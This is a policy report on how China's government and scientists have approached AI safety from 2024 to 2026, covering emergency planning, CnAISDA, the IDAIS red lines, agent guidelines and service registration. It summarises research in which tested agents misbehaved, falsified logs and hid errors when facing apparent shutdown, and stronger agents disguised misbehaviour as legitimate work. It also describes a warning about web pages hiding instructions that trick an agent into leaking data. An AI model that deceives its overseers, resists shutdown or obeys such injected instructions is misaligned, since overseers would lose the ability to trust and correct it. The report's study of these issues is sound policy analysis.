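Translations of this phrase differ. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, suggests "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" as a more direct rendering. BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum’s Resolution on Reforms* (2024) has "AI security supervision system". Zhang and Li (2025), two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, repeat the Party's phrase in their Chinese title, but their English title, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, would lead someone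 who saw it alone to expect a new agency.

### What the Party might have meant

The most ambitious possibility was a new regulator. The word *jianguan* allows for one, but *zhidu* does not require one, and the Decision's final paragraph calls for the Party to "designate competent departments" for each reform, which seems to mean giving the work to existing ministries. Sheehan also warned that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI, so creating a new body would first require much bargaining.

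The clause does not mention testing, but according to Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, many foreign observers took it as a hint that China would set up its own AI safety institute to evaluate frontier models, as Britain and the United States had done. Several Chinese panellists had already responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference in June 2024.

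Others thought Beijing still saw AI governance mainly as controlling content. Sheehan rejects this reading of the clause because the Decision covers generative AI in a separate section. He infers from the neighbouring items, such as industrial accidents and dangerous pathogens, that the Party had large-scale threats to public safety in mind.

The inference is reasonable, but it does not fit the remarks of the official most likely to run an oversight system. On 12 August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, director of the Cyberspace Administration, spoke to Xinhua about what the Decision meant for his field. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and the misuse he wanted to prevent was leaks of personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations. Zhuang was discussing the internet as a whole, so he may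 have combined the clauses on generative AI and AI safety. Still, these are everyday harms, far less severe than a pandemic.

Official commentary did not settle what the clause meant. An explainer that accompanied the Decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, came much closer to the scientists' concerns, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and for general-purpose large models to be safe and controllable. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) identifies the article's author as a senior official in Jiangsu Province, so the article is evidence of how one provincial official understood the clause, or hoped that others would.

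The clause was thus a broad signal to ministries that AI safety was now part of their work. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) described it as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda, and noted that the Decision contained few specifics. Experts close to the government took the clause as an invitation to make proposals. In December 2024 an essay from a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the security authorities, predicted that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years" because the Decision had included it. It recommended keeping AI out of the hands of people who want to build weapons of mass destruction, and making models easier to interpret. Zhang and Li wanted the government to lead, with markets and communities sharing the work, and presented the oversight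 system partly as a way to generate new economic growth.

Reading the clause as a signal best fits what officials did next, and it also means the clause is not yet overdue. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* notes that the Party gave itself until 2029 to complete the Decision's 300 reform measures.

### AI enters emergency planning

The earliest results came in February 2025. On the 25th, the government replaced its 2005 National Emergency Response Plan. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the new plan lists AI safety among the risks that authorities should monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, the Politburo held a study session on "constructing a safer China". According to the readout, it grouped AI with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety and cybersecurity, and called for "preemptive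 prevention" in all of them. Paragraph 51 had grouped AI with the same issues. The repetition supports Sheehan's view that leaders were thinking of AI as a public hazard, though of a kind that ministries believe they know how to manage.

In April the Politburo held a study session on AI, only the second it had devoted to the subject. Singer and colleagues quote the readout's call for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", which was more specific than the Decision, where oversight was called for but not described. Xi listed much the same measures in Shanghai in July 2026. Concordia AI noted at the time that the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 also included emergency response, along with a proposal for international sharing of information about threats.

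TC260 worked out the response part in practice guidelines of 22 September 2025, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes in detail. The guidelines cover three kinds of incident:

- harmful or illegal content, including advice on hacking;
- leaked, altered or poisoned data;
- cyberattacks, including tampering with a model.

A company grades an incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security belongs at the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data belongs one level below.

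The company should prepare by appointing a response team, holding drills and keeping a library of tests up to date. While its service runs, it should monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, with automated alerts. When an incident occurs, it should activate its plan, contain the damage (for example, by suspending the service or retraining the model) and notify regulators. Afterwards it should audit what happened and revise its procedures.

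Concordia AI found only brief references in the guidelines to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control. The procedure would presumably cover an agent that copied itself to an outside server only if the incident counted as a cyberattack or a data breach. Concordia AI argues that the teams and reporting channels could still be used for frontier risks later. That is plausible, since a company that has never practised suspending a service is unlikely to do it well in a crisis.

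Legislation changed less. On 28 October 2025, China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time, adding Article 20 on AI. The article commits the state to improving risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight, but it appears in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and it creates no new duty for developers.

In early 2026 the authorities used their warning system for OpenClaw, an AI agent program that had spread rapidly in China. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued an early warning on 5 February about "relatively high security risks" in certain versions. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that web pages could hide instructions that trick the agent into leaking data, and that the agent could misread what its user wanted. The warnings were useful to people already running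 the software, but they came through channels for ordinary software flaws and concerned a product on the market, not a model still in training.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The next test of the Party's commitment was the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published during the National People's Congress session of March 2026. Five-year plans steer budgets and regulators' agendas, so a phrase that enters one tends to create work for officials. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The plan covers AI safety in more detail than earlier ones did, but the previous plan had already briefly called for faster innovation in AI safety technology. Concordia AI's analysis acknowledges this, so its headline claim that AI safety had entered a five-year plan for the first time is too strong.

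The plan calls for managing risk over AI's full life cycle, with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", which is nearly the wording of the April 2025 readout. It also calls for strengthening the existing algorithm registration and security assessments, and for improving laws and ethical guidelines. The only dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Concordia AI considers general wording sensible in a document that must last five years. That may be so, but the plan doesn't tell officials which AI emergencies to prepare for beyond these three familiar dangers.

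The same vocabulary can also describe the authorities' use of AI to watch for other threats. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) quotes a promise to deepen "the application of AI in security governance" and to improve "perception and early warning". Counting mentions of early warning would therefore exaggerate how much the plan concerns AI safety.

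The plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, though the Chinese term can also mean simply general-purpose AI. Concordia AI found no use of the term in major national policy documents between a 2023 Politburo readout and this plan. The plan therefore encourages work towards the kind of system that most worries the scientists, but its safety passages do not mention their concerns about it.

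In other documents from the same session, the National Development and Reform Commission said it wanted to speed up work on "an AI safety risk prevention and control framework", and the legislature's Standing Committee promised to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, as it had the year before. Concordia AI concluded that no comprehensive AI law was imminent. In a long *People's Daily* article, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an emergency mechanism for AI that would involve several departments and regular drills, which suggests he thought China did not yet have one.

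A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the plan describes "trigger-based regulation", the authorities' habit of letting a technology develop and stepping in quickly once concrete risks appear. This habit helps to explain these choices, since neither early warning nor emergency response requires anyone to slow down beforehand.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Observers had expected China to set up an AI safety institute, and through the autumn of 2024 groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role. Some put up websites that purported to represent it. In February 2025 a coalition of existing institutions launched CnAISDA at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Few observers had predicted that the institute would take this form.

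The coalition had eight founding members. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation are academic institutions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are laboratories. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development are think tanks tied to the industry ministry. The center has little history in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues wonder whether it joined to provide administrative support or to represent development interests. Forming a coalition also meant the government did not have to choose one institution over the others.

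The body's Chinese name uses the word for network (网络), which describes it better than "association". It also puts development before safety, while the English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues suspect the founders adjusted the emphasis for each audience.

In June 2025 the same three researchers could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget for CnAISDA. Its website existed only in English, and the address and telephone number belonged to Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, had a budget of £50 million a year and more than a hundred full-time staff. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues still found no staff or budget specific to CnAISDA, which they described as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". It arranged panels with foreign experts at that year's World AI Conference and spoke for China in international discussions. It did not test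 models itself, though several of its members did.

CnAISDA's launch document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages, goes further than the official texts. In English, the founders ask scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, they ask for early warning (预警) of such systems but do not mention thresholds. They also write that the international community should have the means, which CnAISDA itself lacks, to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models.

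CnAISDA's position in 2026 seems much the same. Concordia AI's account of the Five-Year Plan and its accompanying reports mentions no task for CnAISDA. Its members have continued domestic testing under their own names. CAICT, for instance, invited companies to register for a new round of safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

### The Venice proposals and their official counterparts

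In the Venice statement of September 2024, the IDAIS signatories asked states, as an initial step, to "develop authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks" domestically. These authorities would commit to incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. They would also register models and meet in an international body, but these are separate proposals with their own counterparts in official policy. The signatories wanted the preparations in place regardless of how soon advanced AI might arrive.

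The statement's early-warning thresholds are levels of capability, fixed in advance, which indicate that a model may be close to crossing a red line. Below a threshold, a developer would need to do only limited testing. Above it, the developer would face stricter requirements, and a state could require approval from independent experts before further training or release.

| Venice proposal | Closest official Chinese measure | Adoption by autumn 2026 |
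|---|---|---|
| A domestic authority to detect and respond to AI incidents | The Third Plenum clause; existing agencies share the work | Recommended in general terms, with no dedicated authority |
| Monitoring of models after release | April 2025 Politburo readout; 15th Five-Year Plan | Recommended |
| Contingency plans | TC260's emergency guidelines; AI's listing in the National Emergency Response Plan | Recommended |
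| Incident reporting | Notice to regulators under TC260's guidelines | Recommended |
| Tripwires tied to a model's capabilities | No clear counterpart | Absent |
| Safe shutdown when a model operates outside its intended setting | Circuit breakers in TC260's framework | Recommended |

The two sides do overlap, but less than the table suggests, because they mean different things by "early warning." In Venice, the scientists wanted warnings based on measurements of what a model can do, possibly before its release. Chinese officials have mostly used the term as disaster and cybersecurity agencies do, for an alert that a known kind of trouble has begun or is likely. The OpenClaw case fits that use. An alert system of that kind would miss a model that could help design a pathogen but had not yet been misused, unless someone had tested for that ability and was required to report the result.

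Incident reporting has a similar gap. In its guidelines, TC260 asks companies to report data leaks, attacks and illegal content, but not cases where a model deceived its testers. The Shanghai signatories of 2025 would most want an authority to hear about that sort of event.

One can defend the official approach because regulators have decades of practice with floods, epidemics and network attacks, and familiar procedures tend to work better under pressure than new ones. Most AI incidents so far have also been of the ordinary kinds that TC260 lists. A signatory of the Venice statement could accept all of this and still object that emergency response assumes a disaster that people can see and contain. The signatories asked for preparation "prior to the advent of advanced AIs" because they feared that the first serious failure might be one from which nobody recovers. The underlying disagreement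 is over whether that fear is justified, and it also separated CAICT's low ranking of loss of control from the scientists' warnings.

### Who can stop a model

No Chinese body appears to have an explicit mandate to halt a model because it might cause a catastrophe. The closest equivalent is the Cyberspace Administration's authority over AI services. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out security assessments, which Singer and colleagues say focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. TC260 lists suspending a service among the steps companies should take themselves.

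Chinese regulation concentrates on providers of AI services and exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, according to Concordia AI's summary of an article in *Science* by Chinese legal and industry experts, including the lead drafters of two model AI laws and a DeepSeek employee. A regulator could therefore probably force a chatbot off the market, but it is much less clear whether the same rules would cover a model still in training or one that a company uses only internally. If the developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, suspending a service will not retrieve the copies. The experts suggest "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of possible extreme misuse.

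Chinese officials also have informal power, which may be considerable. A company told by the Cyberspace Administration to halt a training run would be unlikely to ask for the legal basis first. But officials can use this power only if they know about the danger, and they would learn of it through the Venice plan's thresholds, which are missing.

In August 2024, Sheehan suggested that one sign of serious intent would be rules requiring developers to undergo the kind of tests Chinese laboratories were already running. A stronger sign would be an institute like the British or American ones, whose mission and bureaucratic powers would show what the government cared about. He thought China was unlikely to simply copy the foreign model, and it did not. Its institute has a mostly diplomatic mission and no powers, and frontier safety tests remained voluntary.

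A law could change this before the 2029 deadline. In mid-October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was still reporting on "expert draft AI Laws", which are non-binding proposals that scholars write to influence the legislature.

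## Red lines for what AI systems may do

In Beijing, the IDAIS signatories drew five red lines, which are behaviours or abilities that no AI system may ever have. Six months later, the scientists who met in Venice wanted early-warning thresholds that would be triggered before a model reached a red line. Chinese regulators have since described much of the same behaviour and recommended limits on AI agents that partly overlap with these red lines. But as of autumn 2026, no known official text forbade a model to copy itself, accumulate power or deceive its makers.

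### The five lines drawn in Beijing

The signatories of the March 2024 statement called their list non-exhaustive and expected to add to it at later meetings. As IDAIS published it, it contains these limits:

- Copying and improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
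- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons: no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

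The red lines on weapons and cyberattacks concern harm to outsiders, while those on self-copying, power-seeking and deception concern how a system behaves towards the people responsible for it, which is unusual to regulate. Engineers have deliberately built cars that cheat emissions tests, but the signatories feared that an AI system might learn to cheat without anyone intending it to.

Most of the lines limit what a system is able to do. A model that could copy itself to another server without help would have crossed the line even if it had only done so in a laboratory. The power-seeking line limits actions instead. A successful trading program gains influence in some sense, and the signatories did not specify when a gain becomes undue. The copying line, which also covers self-improvement, is the only one that makes an exception for human approval. A company could still use AI to help build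 a better AI if people approved and took part, but the statement does not specify how large their part must be.

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. They listed rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as possible evidence. These differ greatly in strength, since testing shows only the behaviour that testers manage to elicit, while a proof would rule the behaviour out. Proofs about large models are still a long way off. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a formal verification project, for example, but Concordia AI describes it as checking the code that AI agents write, which is much narrower than verifying how the agents behave.

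In Venice, the scientists said developers would have to use this evidence to convince domestic authorities, both for systems in development and for those already released, according to IDAIS. A regulator who suspected that a model was dangerous would therefore not need to prove it.

The scientists presented their list to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day of the Beijing meeting. Officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The announcement does not name the officials, and their enthusiasm may have been politeness to distinguished guests.

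### Naming a behaviour and forbidding it

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework describes nearly every behaviour on the scientists' list, but treats each as a risk to manage. A developer following such a framework judges how serious and likely a risk is, reduces it, and may then release the model with some of the risk remaining. Under a red line, a developer may not release a model that can copy itself without permission, however useful the model is and however unlikely the harm seems. CAICT's ranking of loss of control as a "medium-low priority" is reasonable under risk management but inconsistent with the Beijing red lines.

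Regulators have a fair reason to prefer managing risks to imposing bans. A ban needs a test that can tell a violation from a near miss, and the Beijing signatories were still asking researchers to develop such tests. They wanted the tests ready before there was a meaningful risk of any model crossing a red line.

The strongest official wording on copying and self-improvement is in version 3.0 of the framework, which calls for vigilance over AI that improves itself but does not make human approval a condition. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closer, because they give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. But these users are customers running a finished product, and the Beijing signatories also had in mind a system that builds its own successor, possibly in a laboratory before it has any customers.

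TC260 warns of models that gain power by taking permissions and resources without authorisation. This is easier to check than whether a model gains power "unduly", the scientists' term, because an engineer can look up whether anyone granted a permission. But the warning doesn't cover a system that people willingly keep giving more permissions and resources until they depend on it, which was part of the Oxford signatories' worry.

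Version 3.0 warns of models that mislead testers and hide their abilities. Chinese researchers have also studied this behaviour. In one study summarised by Concordia AI, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telecoms company China Mobile tested ten frontier models as agents in dilemmas where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents facing apparent shutdown falsified logs and hid errors. The dilemmas were designed to tempt the models, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in everyday use, but they show that the models are capable of it. A team at Fudan University found that weaker agents tended to do harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misbehaviour as legitimate work.

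The Chinese document closest to the scientists' list is a risk management framework for developers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. By Concordia AI's own account, the framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research by AI, and collusion between systems, as well as for cyber and biological risks. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators. Its director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow warning lines and red lines at the 2024 World AI Conference, four months after the Beijing meeting, as part of his "45-degree law", which holds that safety should advance in proportion to capability.

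At the 2025 conference, a planning agency official praised the 45-degree law as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety. This gave the general approach some official approval but did not make the laboratory's red lines binding. China's largest companies have promised much less. By July 2025, 22 of them had signed voluntary safety commitments that CAICT promotes. That month's update added a promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" without defining them, and removed the mention of agents.

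### The appeals of 2025

The Shanghai signatories wrote in their July 2025 statement on deception that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI noted the change in tense from earlier IDAIS statements, which had mostly placed such risks in the future. Deception also makes it harder to tell whether a system respects the other Beijing red lines. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a good result on self-copying or weapons is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

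According to IDAIS, the signatories called for a requirement that developers rigorously evaluate advanced models and monitor them before and after release. They also asked governments to agree on verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards, and asked researchers to work on systems that are safe by design.

The demand for verification partly addresses the vagueness of the Beijing list, because outsiders can only check a line that refers to something observable. The Shanghai signatories therefore wrote of actions that AI must never take. Somebody still has to choose those actions. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong), a Tsinghua scholar who favours verifiable safety concedes that it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics from technology, and cites where to draw red lines as one example.

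Besides Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, the Chinese signatories included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer Stepfun, and Tian Tian of RealAI, who had also signed in Beijing. The group again took its statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Chinese media covered it, and Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* quotes Yao praising Shanghai as a place for work on AI safety. The World AI Conference released its Global AI Governance Action Plan the day after the scientists' meeting ended. Concordia AI's list of the plan's safety provisions includes risk assessment, shared testing, information about threats and the tracing of misuse, but no forbidden behaviour. The organisers had presumably drafted the plan before they could read the scientists' statement, so the lack of prohibitions is not a response to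 it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign's website lists more than 300 prominent signatories and 90 organisations. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi signed.

Four Chinese institutions also signed: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute, and Z.ai, the name that Zhipu uses abroad. Zhipu's chief executive signed the 2024 Beijing statement only on his own behalf, but the company itself signed the Global Call. It is unclear what the company agreed to, because the organisers endorse no particular red lines and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

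The organisers distinguish between red lines on what AI systems do and red lines on how people use them. Their examples of prohibited uses include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, passing off an AI as a human, and mass surveillance. They point out that all 193 UNESCO member states have already adopted the principle against mass surveillance. Beijing may find red lines on what AI systems do easier to accept, because a ban on models that copy themselves would not restrict the state's own use of AI, while a strict reading of the surveillance line might.

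In February 2026, ten months before the deadline, there was still no agreed list. The Future Society, one of the call's lead organisers, published *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on discussions in Athens. It covers candidate red lines ranging from manipulation of the public to autonomous control of critical infrastructure. The report presents its specific red lines as ideas with notable support among participants, not as a consensus.

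The Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025 goes beyond all five Beijing lines, because it would forbid a whole direction of research. The statement, organized by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Yao among the scientists who signed. It also names an AI executive called Peng Zhang, presumably the head of Zhipu. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory.

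Five months after the statement, China's 15th Five-Year Plan called for exploring ways to develop AGI. The plan does not directly contradict the signatories, because AGI differs from superintelligence and the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous. But a government that wanted to halt research towards superintelligence seems unlikely to have written it.

### Beijing's response

China's government had an opportunity to respond to the Global Call three days after its launch, when Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke in New York on 25 September 2025 at the meeting that opened the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He argued for sovereign equality and every country's right to develop AI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). He also welcomed the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel as a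 significant step forward, according to *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025). These were China's established positions, and the call's timing probably did not influence them.

As the deadline approached in the autumn of 2026, the government was not known to have endorsed or rejected the Global Call, the Shanghai red lines or the superintelligence ban. The chair's statement that closed the World AI Conference in July 2026 would have been a convenient place for an endorsement because it is nonbinding. The full text, printed by Jiemian News, supports the UN dialogue and panel but includes no red lines and does not mention the call.

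Beijing's silence leaves its options open. Scientists and even government-backed institutes can sign calls for red lines, which shows foreign audiences that China takes the danger seriously, while the state accepts no common prohibition. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu counts the Global Call's signatories among the foreign audiences whose concerns Chinese leaders have reason to share. But sharing a concern commits China to much less than an agreement with enforcement, which might give foreigners a say in which Chinese models are acceptable.

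### Official uses of "red line" and "bottom line"

Chinese officials talked about red lines (红线, *hongxian*) long before AI. The best-known one requires the country to keep at least 1.8 billion mu of farmland, about 120 million hectares. The related term "bottom line" (底线, *dixian*) means the minimum that officials or companies must uphold. In discussions of AI, these terms usually concern content, ethics or how people use a system.

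The rules on content are the oldest and firmest. For example, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI prohibit providers from generating material that incites subversion of state power. Some newer prohibitions concern uses. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI reports that they ban services that offer minors a virtual partner or family member. This ban is effectively a binding red line, but it applies to the provider's business and doesn't cover what a model might do on its own.

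Legal scholars tend to think the same way. The "AI Basic Law" that a group at Nanjing University proposed that April lists prohibited uses, including terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. The proposal has no official standing. The industry ministry and nine other institutions now require universities and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they proceed. This requirement applies at an earlier stage than the rules on services, but Concordia AI's account of the measures describes a review procedure and no list of forbidden model behaviour.

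"Bottom line" is vaguer still. In the 2026 chair's statement, "secure the bottom line of security" appears in a sentence that also covers tiered management, the prevention of misuse and human control. Officials could use it to justify almost any measure. In his speech at the same conference, as MIRI quotes it, Xi calls for governments to "strengthen the line of security", which sounds like a line of defence. Neither phrase names anything that a particular model must never do, so a search for "lines" in official texts would greatly exaggerate how far the scientists' idea has spread.

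### Boundaries for AI agents

Among official Chinese texts, those on AI agents come closest to limiting what AI systems may do. Sinocism's translation of the May 2026 guidelines defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on their own. The guidelines mostly encourage the use of agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the guidelines as part of "AI plus", the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy, and lists their aims as standardised application and innovative development.

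Agents were also the theme of the World AI Conference that July. In his opening speech, Xi asked how *anquan* could be guaranteed when algorithms take part in decisions (People's Daily, 2026). The conference's chair partly answered this in a statement, saying that agents "must operate with clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries", with ways of tracing what they do and raising an alert. The chair also called for stronger "endogenous security", meaning safety built into the agent itself, which resembles the Shanghai signatories' request for systems that are safe by design.

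An agent's boundaries differ from a red line in who sets them. The chair's statement does not say who should set an agent's boundaries, but in practice the developer or the business that deploys the agent would probably do so, and the boundaries would depend on the job. A purchasing agent might have permission to spend money, while an agent that drafts letters would not. The deployer could also widen the boundaries later. Of the red lines in the Beijing statement, human approval can lift only the one on copying. An owner could not, for example, permit a system to deceive a regulator about its abilities.

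The official limits also apply later than the scientists' red lines. The chair's statement calls agents "new forms of AI products and services", and the guidelines use nearly the same phrase, so the boundaries apply only once there is a product. They would not cover a model that deceived its testers during development. Tracing also depends on accurate logs, and agents falsified theirs in the Beijing researchers' tests.

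| Beijing red line | Nearest official wording | Adoption by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without approval | TC260 on self-copying and self-improvement; users' final say over agents | Behaviour named as a concern; human approval recommended for agents |
| Seeking power | TC260 on unauthorised permissions and resources; defined authority for agents | Behaviour named as a concern; limits recommended for agents |
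| Deceiving designers or regulators | TC260 on models that mislead testers; tracing of agents' behaviour | Behaviour named as a concern; tracing recommended for agents |

Standards could turn these recommendations into requirements that companies can test. In its spring 2026 report on agents, TC260 identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI expects a general security framework for agents to come first. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) had already taken effect in October 2025, but it binds only those who choose to adopt it.

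The Cyberspace Administration's own initiative, which it proposed at the conference on 17 July, is only partly about restraint. According to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), it covers common standards, infrastructure, data protection and safety measures. Its full title refers to mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability. According to MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026), it also calls for countries to collaborate on data across borders to support "trusted AI-agent ecosystems". At the conference's smaller forums, Samm Sacks heard related questions about accountability, such as whether agents should bear legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers for life.

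Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's forum that the initiative also includes a section on "respecting diverse governance models". The phrase fits badly with a common list of forbidden behaviour. Even if agents from many countries work together on shared standards, each could still operate under the limits its own government and owner had chosen.

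## Registration, proof of safety and spending on safety research

The scientists who drew red lines also proposed ways to enforce them. Three of their proposals would require companies to tell the government about their most powerful models, prove to outsiders that the models are safe, and spend a third of their research budgets on safety. China already makes companies register many AI services, but the Cyberspace Administration built the register to control what the public reads and sees, and it contains little information about what a powerful model can do.

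### What the scientists wanted governments to require

In their October 2023 statement, published by IDAIS, the Oxford signatories recommended mandatory registration for "the creation, sale or use" of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. Derivatives are modified versions that other people make from a published model. The signatories argued that governments could not yet see emerging risks, and also wanted governments to monitor large data centres.

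In Beijing the signatories added training runs, the long computations that produce a model, to what should be registered. They also allowed for a threshold based on compute, the amount of calculation a run uses (IDAIS, 2024). A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before a run starts, but a model's abilities become clear only later. A compute threshold can therefore alert a government to a model before it exists. The signatories wanted registration to give governments information about dangerous models and ways to stop their distribution and use.

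The Oxford signatories also asked for independent audits of frontier developers' information security and model safety. Developers would give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how a system would behave.

The Venice proposal of September 2024 was much more detailed. A developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to write a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to train further or release. Operators of nuclear plants and railways write similar documents. According to IDAIS, the Venice signatories wanted the case to include a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community and, for sufficiently advanced systems, an account of the company's incentives and lines of responsibility. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. States could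 also require independent experts to approve the case before further training or release.

The signatories asked for proof of safety because they thought testing alone gave only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. But they also said the science needed to control advanced AI did not exist. A strict regulator might therefore have to reject every model past the threshold until researchers learned how to make a convincing case that a model was safe. Some signatories would probably accept that result, but a government trying to catch up with American developers has a reason not to.

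### How companies file AI services in China

The Cyberspace Administration introduced mandatory filing in its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the posts, videos or products each person sees. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, explain that personalised feeds could displace the stories the Party wanted people to see first. The regulator then adapted the system for generative AI. Its April 2023 draft would have held training data and outputs to a standard of "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. After scholars published objections and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, the regulator softened the rules, which took effect that August.

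Filing a generative AI service works roughly as follows:

1. A company plans to offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. It has to file if the service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", meaning that it could shape what many people think or move them to act together. Regulators apply this phrase broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots.
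2. The company assesses the service's security, or pays a testing firm to do it, and writes up the results.
3. The company submits its papers to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. That office reviews them, may try out the service, and passes the case to the national regulator.
4. The company also files its algorithm through an online system. It names the provider, the type of service, the field of use and the type of algorithm, and attaches a self-assessment. The 2022 rules allow ten working days from launch for this.
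5. The regulator publishes a list of the services that have completed the procedure. A company that only connects its app to a model already on the list goes through a shorter registration with the provincial office.

In practice, a company cannot launch a public chatbot in China until the regulator has accepted its papers, even though the process is called "filing". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the system as a licensing regime.

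For the assessment, companies use the basic security requirements for generative AI services that TC260 issued in early 2024 and later turned into a national standard. The requirements list 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values";
- discrimination;
- commercial wrongdoing;
- infringement of other people's rights;
- unreliable answers in services that need high accuracy, such as medical advice.

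The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and at most 5% of a sample it should answer. The second limit stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

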